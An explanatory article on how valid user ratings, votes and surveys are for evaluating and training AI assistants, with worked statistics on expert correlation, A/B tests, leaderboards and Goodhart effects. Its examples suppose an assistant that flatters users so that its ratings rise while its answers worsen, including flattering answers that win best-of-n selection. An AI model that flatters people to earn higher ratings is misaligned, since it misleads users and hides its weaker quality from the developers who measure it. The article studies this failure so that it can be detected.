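# The validity of user self-report for training and evaluating AI assistants

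## What counts as user self-report, and what validity means

User self-report is what people say about an AI assistant, or about the result of using it. Developers gather it with thumbs-up buttons, star ratings, side-by-side votes and surveys. They use it to decide which version of a model to release, and some also train models on it. Both practices assume that users' reports become more favorable when the assistant improves. Psychologists, teachers and doctors make much the same assumption about their own tests and questionnaires, and they call the work of checking it validation.

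Suppose a company has two versions of an assistant, A and B. It gives each version to a random group of users and collects 100,000 thumb ratings for each. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers they rate from A and 82% of those from B. The company also pays six specialists to read 300 pairs of answers against written criteria, without knowing which version wrote which. The specialists pick A's answer in 58% of the pairs. Chance alone would rarely produce either gap, so the company has good evidence that users favor B and specialists favor A. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar real decision about a GPT-4o update that trial users liked but some expert testers found slightly off.

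The users' thumbs ratings and the specialists' ratings may have measured different things. Until the company knows what each measured, it cannot choose between them based on sample size or the judges' training.

### The kinds of feedback

A satisfaction rating is a judgement that the user gives at or near the time of the answer. In *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues (2015) had 60 interns at a technology company each carry out ten tasks with Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each one. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the same kind of rating with only two options. What people mean by "satisfied" depends on the task. In a user study, *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016) found that people making a phone call cared most about whether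 the call went through, while people planning a night out cared about how much effort the planning took.

Users can also choose between two answers. On Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply before seeing the names. Voters don't have to decide what three stars means, so a harsh grader and a generous one can cast the same vote. But a vote for one reply doesn't show whether both were good or both were poor.

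In a self-reported outcome, the user describes what changed, such as a headache easing, a report taking two hours instead of four, or a printer working again. Jiang and colleagues also collected a simple version of this by asking participants how far they had reached their goal. Timing matters a good deal, because a thumbs-up given to a tax answer in March doesn't reflect the user's discovery in September that the answer was wrong.

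Behavioural signals are not self-report, although developers often store the two in the same tables. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trains its social chatbots, lists five signals that the team tried to predict. Users give four of them deliberately: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. The fifth is whether the user sends another message within ten minutes. That message may come from a delighted user, or from one who is trying again because their first question went unanswered.

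Some feedback is a borderline case of self-report. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints and corrections that people typed during ordinary conversations. A user who writes that the answer has the wrong date is reporting on the answer, but when a user only rephrases the question, researchers have to infer the dissatisfaction.

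### Two uses

One way developers use this feedback is to evaluate their assistants. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares how the two groups respond. Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to each version and checked the results after a week. OpenAI's tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so "users preferred B" can refer to what people said, what they did, or a mix of both.

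A leaderboard compares many models at once. Arena's *FAQ* names the statistical method behind its table, the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each model a strength *s* such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

and picks the strengths that best fit all the votes. Equal strengths give a 50% chance each, and the chance climbs towards 100% as the gap widens. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings. In late November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of the table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stood seventh with 1503. On the usual chess scale a lead of 24 points means winning about 53% of the votes between the two. Six places on a leaderboard can be a fairly small difference in what users say.

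The other use is training. A developer cannot ask a person about each of the millions of answers that a model writes while it trains, so it builds a substitute for the person, a reward model. The usual recipe starts with pairs of answers to the same request, in which someone has marked one answer as better. The developer takes an existing language model, changes it so that it puts out a single number *r* for a request *x* and an answer *y*, and adjusts it to make this quantity small:

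$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the leaderboard formula, and this kind of reward model applies Bradley-Terry to answers instead of AI models. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores two points below, in which case training makes a large adjustment toward reversing the order. A thumbs rating doesn't come with a pair of answers to compare, so Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would press the button after a given answer.

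In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Human raters see almost none of these answers, so the reward model extrapolates from answers they have rated. The assistant learns any habits the reward model has picked up from the raters, along with their good judgement.

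Much of what developers call human feedback comes from paid annotators rather than users. These annotators follow written instructions as they read other people's conversations or chat with the model on assignment. At Meta, they answered set questions, such as whether the model had refused for no good reason or repeated a stock phrase. They also ranked alternative replies and rewrote poor ones. Nie and colleagues made these rankings the main reward because the developer can control their quality, whereas user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the user signals, they used only predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation, and only to select training examples. Annotators don't have the user's problem, so they cannot report whether the answer solved it. They are not necessarily experts either. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, which takes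 no special training and does not measure whether the replies were correct.

### Validity belongs to a use

People often ask whether a questionnaire "is valid", as if validity were stamped on the form. The standard definition in educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes from the American professional bodies, ties it instead to interpretations and uses: validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the scores in a certain way for a certain purpose. Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the instrument, in the way that a thermometer is valid because heat moves the mercury. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, who apply this debate to tests of machine-learning models, regard the two views as compatible but work with the one based on use. They write the idea as

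$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

that is, a measurement *M* of some models *F*, together with assumptions *A*, supports an inference *I*. The researcher has to state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence on each one, and shrink the inference to whatever survives.

In the comparison of versions A and B, how good the 100,000 thumbs are as evidence depends on the claim they are used to support. The 82% supports the claim that users liked B's answers when they read them, provided that the people who pressed the button resemble those who did not. The claim that B *helped* users more also requires that liking an answer and benefiting from it go together. Using the thumbs as a reward for training further requires that this link hold for the new answers that training will produce, so the thumbs can be poor evidence for these last two purposes even if they show which answers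 users liked.

Reliability, which is distinct from validity, is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. Researchers estimate it by repeating the measurement. For example, *Reliability of adverse symptom event reporting by clinicians* (Atkinson, Li and colleagues, 2011) compared what different clinicians recorded about the same cancer patient at the same visit. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Counting the words in an answer is perfectly reliable, because every count gives the same result, but the count is a bad guide to whether the answer is correct.

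To learn whether a score tracks what it should, researchers compare it with a criterion, another measure they have reason to trust more. They usually express the match as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no linear relationship, and at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. In the Cortana study, satisfaction correlated at about 0.7 with reaching one's goal, so satisfied users had mostly, but not always, got what they came for. Satisfaction correlated less with the quality of speech recognition, at 0.54 for tasks such as phone calls and 0.37 for web searches. Each user gave all these ratings within minutes, and a good or bad mood would push them in the same direction, so the coefficients probably overstate the real connection.

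A developer choosing between A and B mostly needs discrimination, the ability of a measure to rank the better one higher. A measure can discriminate between single answers (the response level) or between whole models by their average scores (the system level). *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study of AI models used as judges, cites an analysis of cases in which twelve such judges all picked the same answer. The human voter agreed with them in only 60.6% of those cases. This is weak agreement about single answers, but judges and voters could still put whole models in the same order, because errors on single answers may cancel in an average.

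### Noise and bias

Whether errors cancel out depends on their kind. Noise is random error, such as when a user misreads a line or hits the wrong button. It pushes scores up about as often as down, so it averages out as ratings accumulate. In the November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon's score had a margin of error of 10 points either way on 4,255 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, with about twenty times as many votes, had a margin of 3.

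Bias shifts ratings in one direction, and collecting more ratings does not remove it. Some bias does not affect comparisons, because it shifts every score by about the same amount. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on real scientific requests, three AI judges graded the work of nine models. The strictest judge gave an average of 5.37 and the most lenient 6.38, yet they ranked the models in nearly the same order (0.955 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings).

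Bias makes the comparison misleading when it differs between the systems. Suppose users would give A a thumbs-up on 80% of answers and B on 79% if they rated only how much each helped them. But B also praises its users, which raises its score by three points, so the company sees 82% for B and 80% for A. With 400 ratings for each version, the typical random error in the difference would be nearly three points, so B's lead would be inconclusive. With 100,000 ratings each, the error drops below a fifth of a point. The company can then be practically certain that B gets more thumbs-ups, but the extra ratings don't help it notice that B helps users less.

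### What users and experts can each see

Expert judgement is a rating by someone with relevant training who follows stated criteria. Like users' thumbs ratings, it is an imperfect measure, with its own noise and blind spots. Jiang and colleagues wanted users' own ratings partly because outside judges know little about what a particular user was trying to do.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected user corrections that suggest how much of this knowledge is private. An AI model marked only 47.9% of them as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were more specific to the user, as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and then explained that it had to be vegan. A pasta expert could not have marked the first recipe down for that. Giving a large model the corrections that did apply generally raised the share of problems it fixed from 70% to 89%. When only the response written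 with the user's correction fixed the problem, an AI judge that had not seen the correction preferred that response just 34% of the time. These figures are rough, since the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator on the real conversations, and an AI judge is not a human expert. But any outside grader, human or AI, lacks the information in the user's correction.

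Medical studies have compared patients' reports directly with clinicians'. Basch, Jia and colleagues (2009), in *Adverse symptom event reporting by patients vs clinicians*, followed 163 people through chemotherapy for lung cancer while patients and clinicians separately graded the same symptoms. Clinicians' grades for fatigue, nausea and constipation were associated with the risk of death and of emergency visits, while patients' grades for these symptoms showed no statistically significant association. Patients' grades matched day-to-day health better, but this comparison favored patients because the measure of day-to-day health was a questionnaire they filled in themselves. Which grades did better therefore depended on the criterion. Umashankar and Basu (2023), in *Concordance between patient-reported and physician-documented comorbidities and symptoms among Stage 4 breast cancer patients*,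 found that physicians under-reported symptoms and that several patient-reported symptoms did predict survival, so one cannot conclude that clinicians are always the better forecasters.

Users can best judge whether an answer addressed what they wanted, whether they could follow it, and whether the pain eased or the code ran on their own machine. They are badly placed to judge whether a dose is safe, whether a cited court case exists, or whether the answer left out the standard treatment, since many of them asked because they did not know. Arena checked over two million factual claims from its own head-to-head model comparisons and found only a weak positive correlation between how much voters like a model and how accurate it is. Experts can catch errors that users miss. They can also compare conversations. A user whose business plan the assistant calls brilliant can't know that it called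 the previous two hundred brilliant too, but a tester who reads them all will notice.

Neither the user nor an expert can answer some questions at the time of the conversation. If an assistant encourages someone to quit a job, the user can report feeling supported and a careers adviser can judge the reasoning sound or reckless. But whether the advice was good depends on what happens over the following year, and finding that out requires a follow-up with the user.

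## What a moderate correlation with expert judgement allows

Suppose that a user's rating of an answer correlates at 0.4 with an expert's rating of the same answer. A linear prediction from users' ratings would then account for 16% of the variation in experts' ratings (0.4 squared). A developer that compares two answers using one user's rating of each will often pick the worse one. If it compares two versions of an assistant by their average ratings, the order may be right almost every time or wrong almost every time, and the developer can't tell which from the correlation alone.

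### Two answers

Someone picks two answers at random, and a user and an expert each score both. The chance that they put the answers in the same order depends on the correlation and on the shape of the scores. The usual assumption is joint normality: each set of scores follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two. The chance is then

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

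With *r* = 0.4 it comes to 63%, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

The formula is a form of a relation that Greiner published in 1909. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) uses it to convert an ordinary correlation into Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The proof in *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) is geometric. In standard units, the difference between the user's scores for two answers is 0.4 times the difference between the expert's scores, plus unrelated noise. With the expert's difference on one axis and the noise on the other, on matching scales, the pairs form a round cloud of points that is equally dense in every direction. One line through the center separates the pairs where the expert prefers the first answer from those where the expert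 prefers the second, and another line does the same for the user. The lines cross at an angle whose cosine is *r*, here about 66 degrees. User and expert disagree only about the pairs in the two wedges between the lines, which contain 66/180 of the points, or 37%.

The 63% is an average over easy and hard pairs. When the expert's scores for the two answers differ by three standard deviations, the same assumptions give 82% agreement. Agreement falls to 62% at one standard deviation and 52% at 0.2, so a single user's ratings are barely better than chance when the expert scores the two answers almost equally.

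Thumbs ratings don't follow a bell curve, and they order far fewer pairs. If 80% of ratings are thumbs-up, 68% of random pairs tie because both ratings are the same. With thumbs ratings, the formula therefore describes users' satisfaction before they reduced it to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

If a developer built training pairs from single ratings like these, more than a third of the pairs would mark the wrong answer as better, as judged by the expert. A reward model trained on many pairs can average out the random part of this error. But training the assistant then selects answers by their predicted rating, which can weaken the correlation between ratings and expert judgement.

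### Noise in both measures

Some of the disagreement comes from noise, which makes users' and experts' scores match less well than their considered opinions do. The standard correction, known as the correction for attenuation, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{user}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{expert}}}}$$

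Suppose that half the variation in a single user's rating is random error, so its reliability is 0.5, and that the expert's reliability is 0.6. Correcting the correlation of 0.4 for this error gives 0.4/√(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.73. Even if users' and experts' underlying judgements agreed perfectly, ratings this noisy would correlate at only 0.55. The formula for pairs gives 76% agreement at a correlation of 0.73, compared with 63% at 0.4.

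A developer can get closer to the higher figure only by averaging ratings from several users. If five users rated the same answer, their average would have a reliability of 0.83 and would correlate with one expert at 0.52. Adding more users could not raise the correlation above 0.57, because the expert's own error would remain. Clinical questionnaires reduce noise in a similar way, by asking several questions about the same complaint. But users of an assistant mostly get answers that nobody else sees, so a developer can rarely collect five ratings of one answer.

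The correction assumes that users' errors and experts' errors are unrelated. If both groups overrate long answers, that shared bias raises the observed correlation, and the correction then magnifies it. The result is also very sensitive to the reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.4 is corrected to 0.5 if both measures have a reliability of 0.8, but to 1 if both have a reliability of 0.4. The same observed correlation could come from a mediocre measure or from a perfect one obscured by a lot of noise, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with one another.

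In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) measured how closely clinicians agreed when rating conversations for VERA-MH, a test of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. AI models played the users in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Six licensed clinicians rated the conversations, three to each, without knowing which chatbot was involved. They chose one of four categories for each of five aspects, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it steered the user toward human care. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, with an uncertainty range of 0.71 to 0.82.

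That is good agreement by the usual standards, but all three clinicians chose the same category in only 75% of cases. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split (27.5% of disagreements) was between the best category, "Best Practice", and the worst, "High Potential for Harm". This is partly because the scoring rules put an answer in the worst category for a single serious fault, so two clinicians who differ on one item can give the same answer opposite ratings. The clinicians also worked for the same company, trained together on the scoring form and received feedback along the way. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a more varied group might agree less.

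Agreement was much lower among another group of clinicians. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning single chatbot replies were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41. The tasks differ in too many ways to say whether the training, the detailed form or the longer conversations produced the better agreement in VERA-MH. But 0.41 is barely above the 0.4 assumed here between a user and an expert, so on a task like this one, a moderate correlation with an expert would not show that users are worse judges than a second expert.

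If we treat these figures as rough reliabilities and keep 0.5 for the user, an observed correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a corrected correlation of about 0.64 with experts like the VERA-MH clinicians and 0.88 with experts like the second group. Weilnhammer and colleagues also report 0.31 on a stricter measure of agreement, which is lower when one clinician is consistently harsher than another. Using that value gives a corrected correlation slightly above 1, which is impossible, so either the estimates are inaccurate or the errors are not independent.

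In the same study, an AI judge's ratings correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, higher than the clinicians' correlation with each other. A rater whose scores are less noisy than the clinicians' will match each clinician more closely than another clinician can, so the judge could get this result without having better judgement than a clinician.

### Two versions of an assistant

Noise in single ratings matters much less when a developer compares versions, because the comparison averages ratings from thousands of users. The following example assumes that a user's rating has a correlation of 0.4 with answer quality itself, and that ratings differ between versions only because quality does. If version A is better than version B by 0.2 standard deviations of answer quality, A's average rating will be higher by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 standard deviations. For a thumbs-up rate of about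 80%, one standard deviation is 40 percentage points, so A's rate will be 3.2 points higher.

The number of users needed for each version follows from a standard formula, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, take as their starting point:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the gap in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. Detecting a gap of 0.08 requires about 2,450 users per version. Experts who judged quality without error would see the full gap of 0.2 and need about 390 reviews per version. The ratio between these sample sizes is 1/*r*², so detecting the gap takes 6.25 user ratings for every error-free expert review.

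Real experts are noisy too. If their reliability were 0.6, it would take about 650 of their reviews. If the correlation of 0.4 came from a validation study that used such experts, the users' true correlation with quality would be about 0.52, and about 1,470 users would be enough.

On these assumptions, it is easier to collect enough user ratings than enough expert reviews. A large service can collect 2,450 ratings very quickly, while 390 reviews at fifteen minutes each would take experts nearly a hundred hours per version. With 100,000 ratings for each version, A's lead of 0.08 would be about 18 times the typical random error.

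### A bias toward the worse version

The weak point is the assumption that ratings differ between the versions only because quality does. Suppose, as before, that B flatters its users, and that this raises its ratings by 0.15 standard deviations without making its answers any better. Experiments have tested this effect, and a confident tone or attractive formatting might work in the same way. The gap in ratings, A minus B, becomes

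$$0.4 \times 0.2 - 0.15 = -0.07$$

and users now prefer the worse version. In thumbs, the bias is worth six points and B leads by 2.8. The table gives the chance that A, the better version, comes out ahead on average rating.

| Users per version | A ahead, no bias | A ahead, bias of 0.15 toward B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 31% |
| 500 | 90% | 13% |
| 2,450 | 99.7% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

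With about 3,200 users per version, the company has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in favor of the worse one.

A bias reverses the order when it exceeds *r* times the gap in quality, which here is 0.08. A smaller bias is therefore enough when the correlation is weaker or the gap is narrower, and developers usually run these trials on close competitors. If A were better by a full standard deviation, ratings would put it ahead by 0.25 despite the bias.

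Studies that used AI judges in place of users have produced this kind of false certainty. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared translation systems whose outputs people had already scored. From an automatic score alone, they computed margins of error that should have contained the true difference between systems 95% of the time. The margins were very narrow and contained it only about 30% of the time. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found that 95% margins computed from an AI judge's raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repeated trials.

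### Correlation between answers and between systems

A developer is unlikely to catch such a bias by checking how well ratings track expert scores across many answers, because the bias barely changes that correlation. If the correlation is 0.4 within each version, pooling equal numbers of answers from both gives 0.402 without the bias and 0.394 with it. A study of 1,000 answers could not tell the two apart, since the typical random error in a correlation this size is about 0.027. Yet with the bias, the version with better average quality gets the lower average rating. With only two systems to compare, the system-level correlation is therefore −1, even though the response-level correlation is positive.

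With many models, as on a leaderboard, the outcome depends on how much the biases vary. Let *q* be the standard deviation of quality between models and *b* the standard deviation of their biases. If the biases have nothing to do with quality and there are unlimited ratings, the correlation between models' average ratings and their quality is

$$r_{\text{system}} = \frac{r q}{\sqrt{r^2 q^2 + b^2}}$$

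If the models do not differ in bias, the correlation is 1, however noisy individual ratings are. With *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.4, it is 0.85 if *b* is 0.05 and 0.47 if *b* is 0.15. By the formula for pairs, a correlation of 0.47 means the leaderboard would rank two random models correctly 66% of the time, and more votes would not improve this. If models with more appealing styles also tended to be weaker, the correlation could turn negative.

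In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) studied ROUGE-L, which scores an answer automatically by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. Within one question-answering system, ROUGE-L correlated with human judgement at only 0.31, because many correct answers used different words from the reference. Between systems, average ROUGE-L scores agreed well with average human judgements.

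In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five AI judges chose between the answers in 4,000 comparisons that Arena's users had already voted on. The users' votes are the criterion here, so the study cannot show whether the votes were right, but the arithmetic is the same. The judges' agreement with single votes was only 0.05 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, another measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The best two judges nevertheless ranked the nine models almost as the votes did, with 2 of the 36 pairs reversed, while the worst judge reversed 15.

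Collecting more judgements helped the good judges much more than the bad one. The study examined 23 pairs of models that human votes clearly separated. For 22 of them, 25 judgements were enough for each of the two best judges to reliably pick the same winner as the human votes. The worst judge failed to do so on 16 of the 23, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 judgements). In some of these cases, it may have preferred the right model, but too slightly to show in 100 judgements.

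*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found a case in web search where a language model's relevance judgements reversed the ranking produced by human labels. The study compared programs that reorder search results, some of them built on language models, with an ideal ordering made directly from human assessors' labels. Google's Gemini models then judged how relevant the results were, and the best of them reached a kappa of 0.46 with the human assessors on whether a single result was relevant. On the 2019 data, the ideal ordering scored 0.89 and the best language-model program 0.75 when human labels were used. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, they scored 0.86 and 0.95, and every language-model program scored above the ideal.

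This comparison unfairly favoured the human labels, because the ideal ordering was built from them and would score well even where they were wrong. But Balog and colleagues also tested the judge on the ideal and spoiled orderings alone, and its Kendall's tau was 0.60 on the 2019 data and 0.87 on the 2020 data, compared with 0.08 and 0.14 when the language-model programs were included. The judge could rank systems of one kind fairly well and still rank them badly when different kinds were mixed. A developer that validates ratings on small variations of one assistant can't assume the ratings will work on a version with a new personality.

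### Adding expert labels

A developer with many user ratings and a few expert labels can combine them so that the users' bias drops out. Statisticians have long used the method under the name control variates. Recent work calls it prediction-powered inference, because the cheap score usually comes from an AI model's prediction. In the example that *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives, an AI model scores many answers and an expert scores a few. User ratings can take the AI model's place. For each version, the estimate of average quality is

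$$\hat{q} = \bar{E}_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{U}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{U}_{\text{labeled}}\big)$$

where *E* stands for expert scores, *U* for user ratings, and λ for how much weight the ratings get.

Suppose experts review 100 of B's answers, chosen at random from those that users rated. By chance, the average user rating of these 100 is 0.10 standard deviations above that of B's other answers. Answers with higher user ratings tend to be somewhat better, so the experts' average is probably a little high. With λ = 0.4, the formula lowers it by 0.04. The formula uses user ratings only to compare the reviewed answers with B's others, so any increase in ratings from flattery raises both averages equally and cancels in the subtraction.

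The labeled answers must be a random sample. If the developer sends experts mostly answers that got a thumbs-down, the 100 labeled answers are no longer typical and the estimate will be wrong. Some versions of the method allow samples that deliberately favor some answers, but the developer must know how likely each answer was to be chosen. If only a few users press the button, a random sample of rated answers supports conclusions only about rated answers, which may differ from unrated ones.

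Removing the bias means that the ratings contribute very little to the precision of the estimate. With the best choice of λ and plenty of ratings, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − *r*², which is 0.84 here. So 100 expert labels combined with the ratings give the same margin of error as 100/0.84, or about 119, expert labels alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this figure the effective sample size. To halve the number of expert labels, a developer would need a correlation of about 0.71, and at 0.9 it could save 81% of them.

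Better statistical methods won't overcome this limit. Chen and colleagues show that when the relationship between ratings and quality is a straight line, as it is under joint normality, no unbiased method can estimate an average more precisely from the same ratings in large samples. A poor choice of λ can even make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. The original form of the method set λ to 1. With a correlation of 0.4 and scores on equal scales, 100 labels would then give only the precision of 83 labels used alone.

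The figure of 119 is based on a correlation of 0.4 with the labels that experts give. If 0.4 is instead the correlation with true quality, and the experts have a reliability of 0.6, the noise in their labels reduces the figure to about 111. Chaganty and colleagues tried the method on summaries and answers to questions, and saved only 7–13% of the labeling cost because their automatic scores were weakly correlated with human judgement and the human judges disagreed a good deal.

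Cheap scores help more when they correlate more strongly with expert judgement. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) added an AI model's judgements to 30 human labels on a test of product search. This cut the typical error by 21%, about as much as increasing the number of human labels to 48 would have. At Amazon, the method was used with 100 human labels to pick the best of three versions of a working system. An A/B test later gave the same ranking, and daily sales rose by about 4%. This is a single success measured by sales, and the cheap scores came from an AI model rather than from users.

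The developer needs even fewer expert scores if experts score both versions' answers to the same requests, because this removes the effect of some requests being harder than others. In the translation data of Gao and colleagues, using separate inputs for the two systems raised the variance of the human comparison by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. With shared requests, the saving from cheap scores depends on the squared correlation between the gaps in cheap scores and the gaps in expert scores, which may be higher or lower than 0.4. Each user in an A/B test sees only one version, so the developer would need to collect side-by-side ratings to use this method.

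To compare A and B, the combined method needs about 330 perfect expert reviews per version, while experts alone would need 390. If the company has 100,000 ratings for each version, it therefore saves about 60 expert reviews per version. If it could be sure that the bias was the same for both versions, the ratings for each version would be as informative as 16,000 expert reviews. Almost all the value of a large set of ratings therefore depends on the assumption of equal bias, which the company cannot test with the ratings alone.

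Landesberg and Narayan propose checking each new version with a small sample of expensive expert labels. The developer first learns to predict expert scores from cheaper ones on an existing version, then checks whether the predictions are still right on average for the new one. In their trial, an AI model stood in for the expert. The predictions remained right on average for three altered versions of an assistant but not for one built to be unhelpful. That failure is much easier to detect than one between two releases that differ by 0.2 standard deviations. With 50 expert labels for each version, the random error in such a check would be about 0.18, so it could easily pass a version whose whole lead came from bias.

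## Why a usable measure can fail as a training target

A user rating that correlates at 0.4 with expert judgement is good enough to improve an assistant, at least at first. But training makes some previously rare kinds of answers common, and the correlation may not hold for those.

### Keeping the best-rated answer

The simplest way to optimize for a rating is best-of-*n* selection. The assistant writes *n* answers to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. For the arithmetic, assume that the score equals the user's rating, and that ratings and quality are jointly normal, as before. In standard units, an answer's expected quality is then *r* times its rating, so that

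$$E[\text{quality of the winner}] = r \times E[\text{highest of } n \text{ ratings}]$$

The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If ratings correlate with quality at *r* = 0.4, the quality of the top-rated of 16 answers averages 0.4 × 1.77, or 0.71, standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about three quarters of the assistant's ordinary answers. Choosing by quality itself would give 1.77, so choosing by ratings achieves less than half of the possible gain, but 0.71 is still a large gain. The average quality of the top-rated answer rises to 1.00 with 100 answers and 1.54 with 10,000. On these assumptions, selecting from more answers never lowers the expected quality.

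### One flattering answer in a thousand

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 is flattery with a rating of +6 and a quality of −1, while the rest are as before. Only about one ordinary answer in a billion reaches +6, so a flattering answer gets the highest rating whenever the *n* answers include one. The chance that they include at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Answers drawn | Chance that flattery wins | Winner's average rating | Winner's average quality |
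|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.83 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.84 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.99 | −0.16 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 6.00 | −1.00 |

Quality peaks at 0.82 with about 75 answers and then falls sharply, but ratings keep rising, so a developer who watches only the ratings would see steady progress.

As with the bias toward version B, checking the correlation beforehand would probably not reveal the problem. The flattery lowers the correlation only from 0.40 to 0.39, and a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no flattery.

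The result depends on the invented numbers. If the flattery had average quality, heavy selection would erase the earlier gains but would not make the assistant worse than it started. If users rated the flattery +2 instead of +6, the best ordinary answers would outscore it once *n* was large. Selection does real damage only if some bad answers get higher ratings than the best good ones.

### Heavy-tailed error

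*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is true quality and *X* is error, and examines what happens to *V* as the developer demands ever higher scores. The outcome depends on the tail of *X*, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A bell curve has a light tail, while financial gains and losses have a heavy tail, which shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

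If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then demanding higher scores raises quality without limit. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality ends up back where it started, because a very high score most likely comes from a very large error on an ordinary answer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a harsher result when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, with score and quality negatively correlated among the top scores.

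Heavy tails also undermine the usual safeguard, which is to limit how far training can move the assistant from its starting model. Developers measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$KL = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where *P* is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* and *Q* is the starting model's probability. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of about 1.8. Suppose that one answer in a million scores 1,000 points too high, on a scale where ordinary answers differ by a point or so. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by 10 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If errors followed a bell curve, the one-in-a-million answer would score about 4.8 points too high, and the same change would add just 0.05 points.

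Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for text with abnormally high scores and found only small gains, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Thumbs and star ratings have a maximum, which limits the error in any single user's rating, and a developer can cap a reward model's score too.

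The assumption that errors are independent of quality is much more doubtful. In the flattery example, no error exceeds seven points, but the largest errors fall on bad answers. Kwa and colleagues also describe a case in which selection fails even though ratings are correct on average at every level of quality. The ratings are exact for answers more than one standard deviation above or below average quality, and very noisy for those in between. Almost all of the highest scores then go to middling answers whose ratings were too high by chance.

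### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens.

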